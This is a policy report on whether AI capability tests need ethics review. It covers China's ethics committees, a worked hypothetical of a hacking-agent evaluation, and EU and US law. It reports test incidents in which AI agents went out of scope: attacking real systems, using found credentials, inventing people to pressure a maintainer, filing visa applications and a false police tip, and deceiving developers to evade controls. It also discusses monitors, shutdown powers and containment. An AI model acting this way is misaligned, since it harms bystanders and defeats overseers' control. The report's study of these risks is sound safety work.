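The science ministry should be able to count the committees through the registration platform, but it does not appear to have published how many review AI nationally, or to publish their decisions. The 2023 measures require organisations to make their review system and procedures public, but not the outcome of each case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a committee has refused an AI project, or whether any has considered a dangerous-capability evaluation.

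The best evidence on the quality of review is a survey of 313 Chinese organisations that carry out research and innovation. The survey, reported in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026), found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ineffective ethics reviews, weak systems for training staff and monitoring risks, and an urgent need for companies to improve. It covers research ethics in general and relies on organisations' answers to a questionnaire, which might make the organisations look better than they are. Two of the three researchers work at an institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, which helped to issue both sets of measures, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failings.

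The industry ministry began a pilot of the AI measures on 1 June 2026. It chose provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that each province was to nominate one or two cities, which would set up committees and review centres and test the procedure on real projects. The ministry also wanted a database of cases and more than five new standards. In August, vice-minister Xin Guobin said several cities were carrying out reviews, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸工信部副部長：中國已經有近200項人工智慧關鍵標準成功研製*.

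The provincial authorities had to conduct at least three second reviews during the six-month pilot. This modest target suggests that officials had little experience with the procedure, although it had existed on paper since 2023. The pilot was due to end on 30 November, and the ministry had apparently not published any results by early December.

Enforcement of China's other AI rules is much more visible. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review by lawyers, found that penalties in 2025 mainly concerned harmful content and failure to register. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of a chatbot app whose characters had produced vulgar content. The 2026 police inspections found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies inspected, and more than 200 AI services without the required cybersecurity paperwork. No company appears to have been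 publicly punished for testing an AI model without an ethics review.

The police bureau also warned that it would disregard any safety policy that a company could not prove it had carried out, and might treat such a policy as evidence of poor management. If regulators took the same view of ethics review, a company could not satisfy them just by registering a seven-member committee.

### Independence from employers and the state

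A Chinese company provides its ethics committee with staff, an office and money, and must ensure that the committee can work independently. The measures require members to give independent opinions and to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. They do not specify who appoints the members, and they do not protect members from dismissal. An engineer on the committee might have to vote on a project that her manager has promised to finish by a deadline.

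An ethics committee can be very close to its employer, as at the University of Science and Technology of China's institute in Suzhou. In April, the institute issued an ethics charter that requires researchers to apply for review before starting AI projects that raise ethical questions (中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院, 2026). A joint meeting of the institute's Communist Party and administrative leaders approved the charter. These leaders could presumably change the committee's rules in the same way, though their approval of the charter does not prove that they interfere in individual cases.

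Service centres could be more independent, since a centre can turn down a project without harming its own research. The measures bar a centre from conducting both the first and second reviews of the same project, but do not specify who pays for the reviews. If applicants can choose a centre and pay it a fee, they may look for a lenient one.

Chinese scholars have welcomed the second review. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, describe it as a new model for projects with larger ethical risks. The review gives some protection against an employer that wants its own project approved. But a government authority chooses the panel, and the 2023 measures require the panel to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. The industry ministry, which leads on AI ethics, is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. In a state newspaper's report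 on the AI measures, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the expert Wei Yiming called them an important improvement to the existing system.

Foreign observers have paid more attention to the state's role. Geopolitechs describes a system in which organisations review themselves while the state keeps ultimate authority. Georgetown's CSET, in its introduction to the 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the committees' task as confirming that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. The AI measures do not mention the Party's leadership, but "public order" is broad enough to cover it, so a committee could protect the government from criticism as well as a water plant's customers from harm.

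There seems to be little research on whether AI committees in China resist pressure from their employers or from officials, and such research would be difficult without published decisions. CGTN's *China forms new ethics body to guide emerging tech* (2026) reports that a new national society for technology ethics, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, will bring together experts from different fields. The society's members could study the question if the ministries gave them the registered committees' annual reports.

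## How a compulsory review of an AI test would work

None of these legal systems has an ethics review designed for tests like AISI's. A country that wanted one would have to decide which tests need review, who applies, what a committee can order, and when its approval expires. A hypothetical test can show how those decisions work together.

A testing firm in Leeds wants to find out whether a developer's new model can break into a hospital's computers. The firm has built a simulated hospital network and plans 120 runs. In each run, an agent will have 12 hours to find a protected file. The developer will switch off the model's safety filters. The agent will need to download tools, so the firm wants to let it reach three public websites: a library of software packages, a code-hosting site and a collection of technical manuals.

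### Which tests need review

A law could apply to "research", as the American rules do, but an organisation can often call the same activity something else. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes an algorithm that underestimated the future health needs of Black patients. Hospitals used it to manage cases, which did not count as research, so no IRB oversaw it. The Leeds firm could likewise call its test a commercial service.

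Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, and colleagues proposed in 2021 that risk and uncertainty, rather than the label "research", should trigger the review of health research involving AI. According to Relias Media, regulators would have to make that change because individual institutional review boards cannot. Uncertainty matters because a test can be dangerous in ways nobody has measured. If the Leeds firm were testing a model with two years of logs from similar tasks, a committee could estimate how often it misbehaves, but nobody has yet watched the new model spend 12 hours on a hacking task.

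If the law required review only for "risky" tests, the evaluator would have to judge the risk before anybody else saw the plan, and AISI's experience shows that a competent evaluator can get this wrong. The requirement needs to depend on features that an outsider can check, such as whether the test has human subjects, what capability it measures, and what the agent can reach.

Two papers from 2026 show why the choice of trigger matters. *Agent Meltdowns* gave agents simple, harmless tasks on the live internet and introduced errors to see how the agents would react. The researchers audited the agents' outbound connections only after peer reviewers prompted them to, and found no unauthorised contact with third parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* set hacking challenges in an isolated environment and used stored web pages instead of live sites. A review triggered by dangerous capabilities would cover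 the isolated hacking but miss the harmless tasks, although only the agents on the live internet could have reached third parties.

| Test | Is it "research"? | Human subjects? | Dangerous capability? | Outside access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test of July 2026 | Arguable | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless tasks on the live internet | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated hacking challenges | Yes | No | Yes | No |
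| The 2025 laboratory trial with novices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Leeds test | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes, to three sites |

Outside access is the best single trigger for protecting bystanders, but a law would need to combine it with others because it would miss the laboratory trial, whose volunteers also deserve protection. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, comes close to a usable definition. It treats cyber testing as higher-risk if the model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or if the evaluator has reduced the model's safeguards. Nearly every test of an agent would qualify, since an agent without tools can't do much. A law could use this definition to decide which tests an evaluator must register, and require a committee's approval only for those with outside access,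 volunteers or a dangerous capability.

An access trigger also has to deal with mistakes like those behind Anthropic's four incidents, since evaluators who believe their agents are offline see no reason to apply for review. The law could presume that an agent has outside access unless the evaluator has tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment and recorded that the attempt failed.

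### Who applies, and to which committee

Several organisations may share responsibility for one test. For example, Irregular provided the environments from which both Claude and OpenAI's models reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). A contractor can describe the network but may know little about how an unreleased model behaves, and the model's developer may never have inspected the network.

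The organisation that can start and stop the runs, which is the Leeds firm in the example, should probably apply, because it can carry out whatever the committee orders. The developer would add a signed statement giving the exact version of the model, the filters it will switch off, and any misbehaviour it has already seen. If the firm had bought its simulated hospital from a contractor, the contractor would sign for the network. The signatures would make clear who was responsible for checking each part.

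The committee could be part of the organisation running the test, where it would understand the work and could see confidential plans without a long negotiation. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies' committees often have more resources than universities' committees, but that many keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. Friesen similarly criticises technology companies' boards, many of which are advisory, internal and hidden from the public.

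Several evaluators could instead share a committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that joint projects often go to several committees with different standards. With a shared committee, the Leeds firm and the developer would need only one decision. The institute recommends hubs where committee members from different organisations train and exchange cases, and a shared committee would do some of this in its ordinary work. It would need good security, since its files would hold plans for attacking many kinds of computer system.

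A state committee could review classified tests and wouldn't depend on the evaluators' goodwill. But the state also runs risky tests, as AISI's case showed, so the committee would sometimes review another part of the government. Australia has announced a division of labour that might reduce this problem. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce duties on the most advanced AI companies, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announced duties include allowing independent evaluations and reporting incidents rapidly, but not ethics review of tests. The government hasn't yet published a draft law.

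Britain has no obvious body to carry out the review. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute to industry-wide standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. If AISI reviewed the Leeds test, it would also be judging a firm that does much the same work.

The best arrangement may be for the evaluator's own committee to review the simpler tests and an outside committee to review the rest. The main weakness is that the evaluator might classify every test as simple. Outside audits of those classifications, like the ones in the American policy on dangerous pathogens, would partly address this. The Leeds test would go to the outside committee because it involves the live internet and an unfamiliar model.

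### What the application contains

Research on medical committees suggests that a review form should make members compare risks with benefits. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* reports a survey of 148 institutional review board (IRB) chairs about trials whose risks and benefits are highly uncertain. Ninety-one percent thought their board weighed the risks and benefits very well or excellently, yet more than a third did not feel "very prepared" for key parts of the job. Over two-thirds would value more help, such as a standard procedure.

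*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study that observed board meetings at ten large medical institutions, covering 104 reviews. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half of them they never compared the risks with the benefits. A committee on AI tests might develop a similar habit, for example by discussing the wording of the agent's prompt at length without asking whether the agent needs internet access.

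The Leeds firm's file could contain:

- the question that the test should answer, and why a fully isolated test would not answer it
- the developer's statement about the model
- a list of the systems in scope, the three websites, and what the agent may do on each
- a record of attempts to reach other sites from inside the test environment, all of which failed
- an account of who could be hurt if the controls failed, including people outside the test
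- a plan for live monitoring, with the name of the person who can stop the runs and the result of a shutdown drill
- proof that a person has solved the challenge by the intended route
- plans for storing and publishing the results

AISI has begun checking that its challenges are solvable, after the faulty prompts in July. The shutdown drill comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which tells evaluators to test their emergency procedures. A drill can reveal, for example, that the only person with the password is sometimes unavailable.

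The firm would also describe the wider effects of its work, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends. It might point out that hospitals could repair the weaknesses that the agent exploited, and that criminals could learn from the same results. Committees would need common principles to judge such statements consistently. The institute wants national research bodies to write a "Belmont 2.0" for AI and data science. Until such principles exist for AI tests, two committees could read the Leeds file and reasonably disagree about how much danger to outsiders is acceptable.

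### Quick or full review

Many IRBs sort studies into two groups, minimal risk and everything else. *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials*, which concerns emergency care for newborns, argues for a continuous scale, because under the two-group system a study just above minimal risk can get the same scrutiny as the most dangerous ones. It also argues that boards should consider risks to people outside the trial. A continuous scale would be hard to write into law, but a law could set more than two levels of risk.

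| Type of test | Review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with ordinary safeguards in an environment that the evaluator has shown to be sealed | Registration only | None |
| A dangerous-capability test in a sealed environment | Two members, either of whom can send it to the full committee | One week |
| A test with volunteers or limited access to the live internet | The full committee | Three weeks |
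| A test that could change outside systems, or that deliberately contacts people who have not agreed to take part | The full committee with specialist advice, approving one stage at a time | Three weeks for each stage |

The levels and deadlines here are only one possibility. To account for uncertainty, the law could move a test up one level if the model is new or much more capable than those the evaluator has tested before. The Leeds test would then move from the third level to the fourth, even though the firm does not intend the agent to contact anybody.

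The review also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would let dangerous tests through whenever the committee was busy, and automatic refusal would let the committee block a test by ignoring it. Sending the overdue application to a different panel would avoid both problems but cost more. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that committee work is often voluntary and unpaid, and that members may lack the time to review an application properly. It recommends paying for staff time and outside experts. Committees would find it hard to meet a three-week limit without that funding.

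### The decision, and approval in stages

The committee could approve the test, approve it with conditions, send it back for changes or refuse it. Friesen and colleagues recommend giving IRB members clear authority over approval. In Leeds, that could mean the developer waits for the committee's written decision before giving the firm access to the unfiltered model.

The first question is whether the agent needs the live internet. *Agent Meltdowns* explains that hosting a full copy of the internet was too expensive. The Leeds firm does not need a full copy, because its agent will use only three sites. The firm could store the most popular packages and manuals on its own machines. It replies that a skilled attacker chooses unusual tools, so a small collection might make the model look less capable than it is.

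This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify starting with live access. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, drawing on an article by Ava Callegari, recommends that evaluators begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to closely monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval for any action that changes something.

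The committee therefore approves a pilot of 20 runs in which the agent sees copies of the three websites. The copies include decoys, such as an account for a fictional software maintainer, which a member of the firm's staff controls. If the agent tries to deceive the maintainer, the firm learns about it without involving a stranger. The committee will decide on the other 100 runs after reading the pilot's transcripts.

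### What a pilot of 20 runs can show

In AISI's test, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. If each Leeds run had the same chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one out-of-scope run in the pilot would be:

1 − (112/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A single run has a 112/122 chance of staying in scope, or about 92%. The chance that all 20 runs stay in scope is that fraction raised to the 20th power, about 18%, so the pilot would have an 82% chance of revealing the problem. The pilot would use decoys because, on the live internet, it would have the same 82% chance of taking an unauthorised action against the outside world.

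A clean pilot, in which the agent stayed in scope in all 20 runs, would give only limited reassurance. At AISI's rate, there is almost a one in five chance of a clean pilot, and the agent would still go out of scope in about eight of the remaining 100 runs, on average. Even under ideal conditions, 20 clean runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 14%.

AISI's average also hides large differences between models. AISI's counts give very different answers if the Leeds model behaves like one of the two that went out of scope:

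| Model whose rate the pilot shares | Out-of-scope runs in AISI's test | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 44% |
| All seven models together | 10 of 122 | 82% |

Nobody can know beforehand which row applies to a new model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, and a pilot of 20 runs would almost certainly miss anything that rare. The rate also depends on the set-up. AISI's agents had open internet access and some had faulty prompts, so the Leeds rate could well be lower than AISI's. It could also be higher if the new model is more persistent.

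The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but some of AISI's agents used accounts that another agent had left behind. Suppose, as an extreme case, that runs came in groups of five and that either every run in a group went out of scope or none did. Twenty runs would amount to four independent trials, and the chance of seeing the problem would fall from 82% to 29%. What agents leave behind can also accumulate, so the first 20 runs might be safer than the next 100. The firm can wipe its own machines after each run, but not the public websites that agents have used.

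Finally, the pilot helps only if somebody notices what the agents do. If monitoring caught half of the out-of-scope runs, the chance of detecting at least one would be 57%. AISI might have learned of its agent's attack much later if the agent hadn't used an anonymity network.

The committee should therefore read all 20 transcripts, not just count the failures. Suppose one Leeds agent tries to open an account on the copied code site to ask the fictional maintainer for help. A polite question is much less alarming than a fake identity, but it shows that the agent may approach strangers when it gets stuck. The committee approves live access for the remaining runs on condition that the agent can only download, with no ability to open accounts, post messages or upload files, and that its prompt states that everybody outside the simulated hospital is off-limits.

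The Australian Signals Directorate warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone, so the firm also has to enforce these limits in its network. That control could fail too, as OpenAI's did. Even a download request can carry stolen data out in the web address.

### Monitoring and the power to stop

The committee cannot watch the live runs itself, because its members have other jobs and a run might go wrong at night. It can require the firm to have an automatic monitor that blocks forbidden actions, and a person on duty who can end a run without asking permission. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, made a similar point about AISI's incident when he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting trouble afterwards would not be enough.

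The duty officer should not work for the person running the test. Diario TI argues that a team trying to measure the most a model can do should not be the only one to decide whether a connection or an action is still acceptable. The Leeds test leader has promised the developer results by Friday and might be tempted to let a suspicious run finish. A security officer with a different manager has less reason to delay stopping it.

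The committee also has to decide how much misbehaviour stops the whole test. If every blocked action halted all the runs, an agent that misbehaved at AISI's average rate might halt the Leeds test about eight times in 100 runs. A more practical rule would end only the run in which the network blocked a forbidden action, but end all of them if anything reached an outsider. If that happened, the approval would lapse until the committee met, and the firm would have to tell the affected person within a day.

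During the 31st live run, the agent finds that a tool doesn't work and tries to message the programmer who wrote it. The network blocks the message, and the officer ends the run. The firm reports this to the committee the next morning, and the other runs continue. If the message had got through, the programmer would have received an apology and an explanation, and the firm would have lost at least several days.

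### Renewed review when the model changes

After 50 live runs, the developer offers the firm a new version of the model that solves harder challenges. The firm wants to use it for the remaining 50, since hospitals will soon face attackers who have it. The committee's approval should not cover the new version, because the pilot measured only the old one. Extending the approval would repeat AISI's mistake with Mythos 5.

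An approval could name a model version, a set of permissions and a number of runs, and lapse if any of them changes. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the developer would also have to freeze the version during the test or tell the firm running the test about updates. A change that makes the model less capable or reduces its access could require only notice to the reviewers, not a new approval.

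A renewed review could build on the first. The firm could repeat the pilot with the new version and the same decoys, and the committee would read 20 new transcripts alongside the file it already knows. If the agent behaved no worse than before, two members could complete the review within a week. Otherwise, the full committee would meet. The delay would be annoying, but if the firm finished the old test without a break, hospitals would mostly learn about a model that attackers had stopped using.

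The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests reviewing research in stages, with one evaluation when researchers collect data and another when they publish. For tests like this one, changing the model should start a further review.

### Appeals and publication

Suppose the committee refuses to let the agent read discussions on the code site, and the firm thinks this will spoil the results. A right of appeal would protect the firm from an unreasonable decision. Appealing to a different committee, as in Denmark, is fairer than appealing to the body that refused, as in China, but an appeal that takes months could outlast the model. A small appeal panel could decide within two weeks, and the disputed condition would stay in force until then.

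The owners of the three websites should also have a say. GitHub confirmed that some actions by AISI's agents had violated its terms of service. The Leeds firm could ask the sites for permission before the live runs, and the committee could let an owner who objects appeal too. Ordinary bystanders can't use such a right beforehand, but anyone the agent had contacted could ask the committee to hear them before the runs resumed.

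When the test ends, the committee reviews what the firm will publish. The firm might release the model's success rate and the general weaknesses it exploited, but wait to describe specific flaws until hospital software companies have had time to repair them. *Who Owns This Agent?* made a similar compromise. It withheld agents' raw logs, which contained personal information, but released the data needed to reproduce its results.

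The committee should also publish its decisions. Both the Ada Lovelace Institute and Friesen's group want companies' committees to be more transparent. A detailed notice before the test could let a developer prepare its model, so the committee might at first publish only that it has approved the test. Three months after the last run, it could add the type of access, the conditions, the number of out-of-scope runs and the reasons for any appeal decision. It should also publish refusals, without the dangerous details, because outsiders otherwise couldn't tell whether it ever refuses anything.

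### Review on behalf of the AI system

*What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* proposes a review to protect the AI systems used in experiments. Its author argues that future systems might have welfare that an experiment could harm, perhaps by leaving them stuck in a loop. The author adds that people might one day want to make bargains with AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs, and would find this easier if they had treated earlier systems honestly. The author thinks current models are unlikely to have welfare, and would accept an internal policy or a voluntary commitment instead of mandatory approval.

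The usual rules on consent fit AI systems badly. A model that was secretly working against its developer might refuse the experiments that would expose it. The author tentatively suggests, among other solutions, letting a model refuse a limited share of experiments, perhaps 1%. Evaluators could also monitor a model for signs of distress or a wish to leave. In Leeds, such signs would give the duty officer another reason to end a run.

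The author also considers a rule against deceiving a model about whether it is connected to the internet. Such a rule might make some tests less informative, since a model that knows an environment is artificial may behave differently. But Anthropic's agents attacked real systems after prompts wrongly told them they were offline. To protect bystanders, a committee could require evaluators to tell the agent the truth about its connection, without deciding whether the agent has any welfare of its own.

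## Should the law require ethics review before risky AI tests?

The Leeds example shows that a compulsory review could work on paper, but not that a legislature should create one. Jordan's 2019 plan for AI research committees came close to proposing such a duty. The debate in 2026 has mostly been about other measures, such as outside audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns. The argument for compulsory ethics review is therefore a reconstruction, and most of the people whose views support it were arguing for something else. It has four premises:

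1. Some AI tests endanger people who have not agreed to take part.
2. Evaluators have reasons to underrate that danger.
3. Existing law does not require anyone to weigh the danger before the test.
4. A compulsory committee would weigh it well enough to justify the cost.

### Danger to people who have not agreed

The first premise is only that some tests are dangerous, and the incidents of 2026 settle it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. The executive thinks there were really over 80, and that about half of the incidents reached somebody outside the developer involved. Security companies have an interest in alarm about hacking, but half of the roughly 30 disclosed cases is still about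 15.

In one of the less famous incidents, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public web form, 19 of them in August, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The department processed none of them.

Most known cases have caused little harm, so a critic could accept the premise and still object. But the harm was sometimes small only because a stranger was careful, like the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code, and evaluators can't rely on that.

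A duty that covered only planned tests would also miss some of the danger. OpenAI told CNN that most of the agent activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research, such as looking up public web pages (*Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*). But its agents had also used login details they found online to get data from the Census Bureau.

### Why an evaluator might underrate the danger

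The evaluator benefits from a realistic test, while strangers bear part of the risk. Economists call this an externality, a standard reason for regulating pollution. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, similarly objected to the public bearing the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments".

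Evaluators also work under time pressure. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that under a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A team with four days will be tempted to reuse the network settings from an earlier test without checking whether they suit the new model.

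Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators feel they must watch what they say so that companies will invite them back. She was worried that evaluators would soften their findings, not that they would run unsafe tests. But an evaluator who hesitates to call a model deceptive in a published report may also hesitate to do so in an application to an ethics committee.

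Evaluators do have reasons to be careful, including their reputations. After the summer's incidents, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, apparently without any law requiring it. Yet AISI, which had no product to sell, still misjudged the risk because it did not revisit an old decision quickly enough. The second premise is therefore true partly because of self-interest and partly because of habit. A fine might correct the self-interest, but correcting the habit requires someone to re-examine old decisions.

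### The European Union's AI Act

A law on AI testing might govern how evaluators conduct a test, what developers do with the results, which incidents they report, or who may work as an evaluator. The third premise is about how evaluators conduct tests.

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires prior approval for some tests. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, such as software that ranks job applicants, must submit a testing plan to a national regulator and generally needs the informed consent of the people involved. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies.

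Article 60 would not have covered AISI's test even if AISI had run it in France. The act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include hacking agents, and the article is about trying out a system for its intended purpose. But Article 60 shows that legislators can write a rule requiring approval before AI tests, with a deadline.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to report serious incidents. Developers must also assess large-scale risks, including any from developing the model, which might cover a dangerous test. But they make that assessment themselves, and the risks have to be serious for the EU as a whole, so pressure on a single maintainer would hardly count.

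A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the act. It covers evaluation methods, outside evaluators and incident reports in more detail, but developers still decide whether to run a particular test. According to NPR, the act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that they must also publish a report with the results of their risk assessments before they release or modify a leading model. These duties concern safety policies and results, not how developers run tests. Another duty, in the bill text from the California Legislature, comes a little closer to that, because developers must send the state information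 about assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But "catastrophic" here means something like more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. Companies must report incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). They must also report a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. The OpenAI agents that rebuilt a message board the company had deleted might meet this definition. The agent that invented people to pressure a maintainer probably would not, because it deceived an outsider.

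A report is normally due within 15 days. The deadline falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's law inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

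In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI companies, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that companies don't have to get an audit. A test of whether a model can hack a hospital may not count as an audit under these laws, because it measures the model's abilities rather than the company's controls.

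The federal government has focused on incident reporting. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, told companies to disclose incidents immediately. An official quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) said this was "not optional". But TVN24, citing Axios, reports that the statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

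A week later, three federal agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. One practice is to carry out a structured risk assessment before an evaluation and to start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. This is the nearest American equivalent to ethics review of a cyber test. But National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* stresses that the practices are voluntary. The leaders who decide whether the evaluation can start also want its results.

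| Measure | Conduct of tests | Safety policies or results | Incident reports | Evaluators' standing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only real-world trials of listed systems | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's 2025 law | No | Yes | Yes, above a high threshold | No | Yes |
| New York's law | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's 2026 laws | No | Only what audit reports contain | No | Yes | Yes, for auditors |
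| Federal statement of October 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

In Europe and the United States, the third premise is nearly true for tests of hacking agents. It is false for federally funded uplift studies, which usually need IRB approval, and for many tests in China, whose 2026 measures require ethics review. Negligence law already encourages care: a company that can foresee its agent breaking into a stranger's database, and does nothing about it, may have to pay damages, but nobody outside the company checks its reasoning until after the harm occurs.

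### What California's expert group recommended

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies and four outside experts how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Under California's proposals, the state would set safety standards and license the organisations that check whether companies meet them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies, so that companies no longer hire their own. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. State officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model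 and, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would apply while a court reviewed it.

Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' account of the recommendations includes prior approval of individual tests. The proposals could increase the number of risky tests, because the governor's announcement, published as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), calls for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Tests during training would need especially good containment, since an unfinished model may not yet have been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, which could include rules about containment and bystanders if legislators asked for them.

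The recommendations have no legal force, and California's legislators can't propose bills based on them until they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Californians have already considered requiring checks before AI development. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols before they began training a model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A proposed ballot initiative goes further, with a state commission that would receive notice of planned increases in AI capability and could sometimes delay them, according to the summary in the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. Neither proposal is about the ethics of a test, but a commission that can delay a more capable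 model could presumably also delay a test of one.

### Whether a committee would be worth its cost

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. A simple inequality shows what it depends on. Review is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance that the test harms an outsider, r is the share of that harm that review would prevent, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the review, including the delay.

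Suppose a review costs £30,000, the test has a 5% chance of harming somebody, and the committee would prevent half of the expected harm. The review pays for itself only if the harm would exceed £1.2 million. A false tip to the police costs far less than that, while a break-in at a company that hosts other developers' software could cost more. If the chance of harm is one in 10,000, the threshold rises to £600 million. These invented figures show why requiring full committee review of every AI test would waste a lot of money, unless almost any test could lead to a catastrophe.

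Nobody knows the value of r. Even for IRBs, which have existed for decades, there is no good count of the injuries they have prevented. The value would also vary from test to test. A committee could have acted on the warning signs in AISI's plan, but to catch the error in Anthropic's plan, it would have had to demand proof that the agents were offline.

The premise is therefore plausible for a fairly small group of tests: those in which an agent can reach outsiders, those that deliberately deceive strangers, and those that give volunteers dangerous knowledge. It is weak for hacking tests run in an environment the evaluator has shown to be sealed.

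Ziosi supports a more cautious approach to lawmaking in general. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. California's 2025 law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks first. It trusts companies to manage those risks and lets the state verify what they disclose. Someone who takes this view might want several years of incident reports before creating any committees. But reports alone will never reveal r, because measuring it requires committees to review some tests. A legislature could require ethics review for three years, publish what the committees changed, and let the law expire unless it had clearly helped.

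### Delay, and fewer safety tests

Most objections to the duty come from disputes about audits or medical ethics committees and have to be adapted to AI tests. The most obvious is delay. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. At that rate, capabilities grow by about 10% during a three-week review but more than double during a six-month one. A three-week wait would be tolerable for research on how models behave in general, but too long for an outside evaluator who has to finish before a model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that such evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

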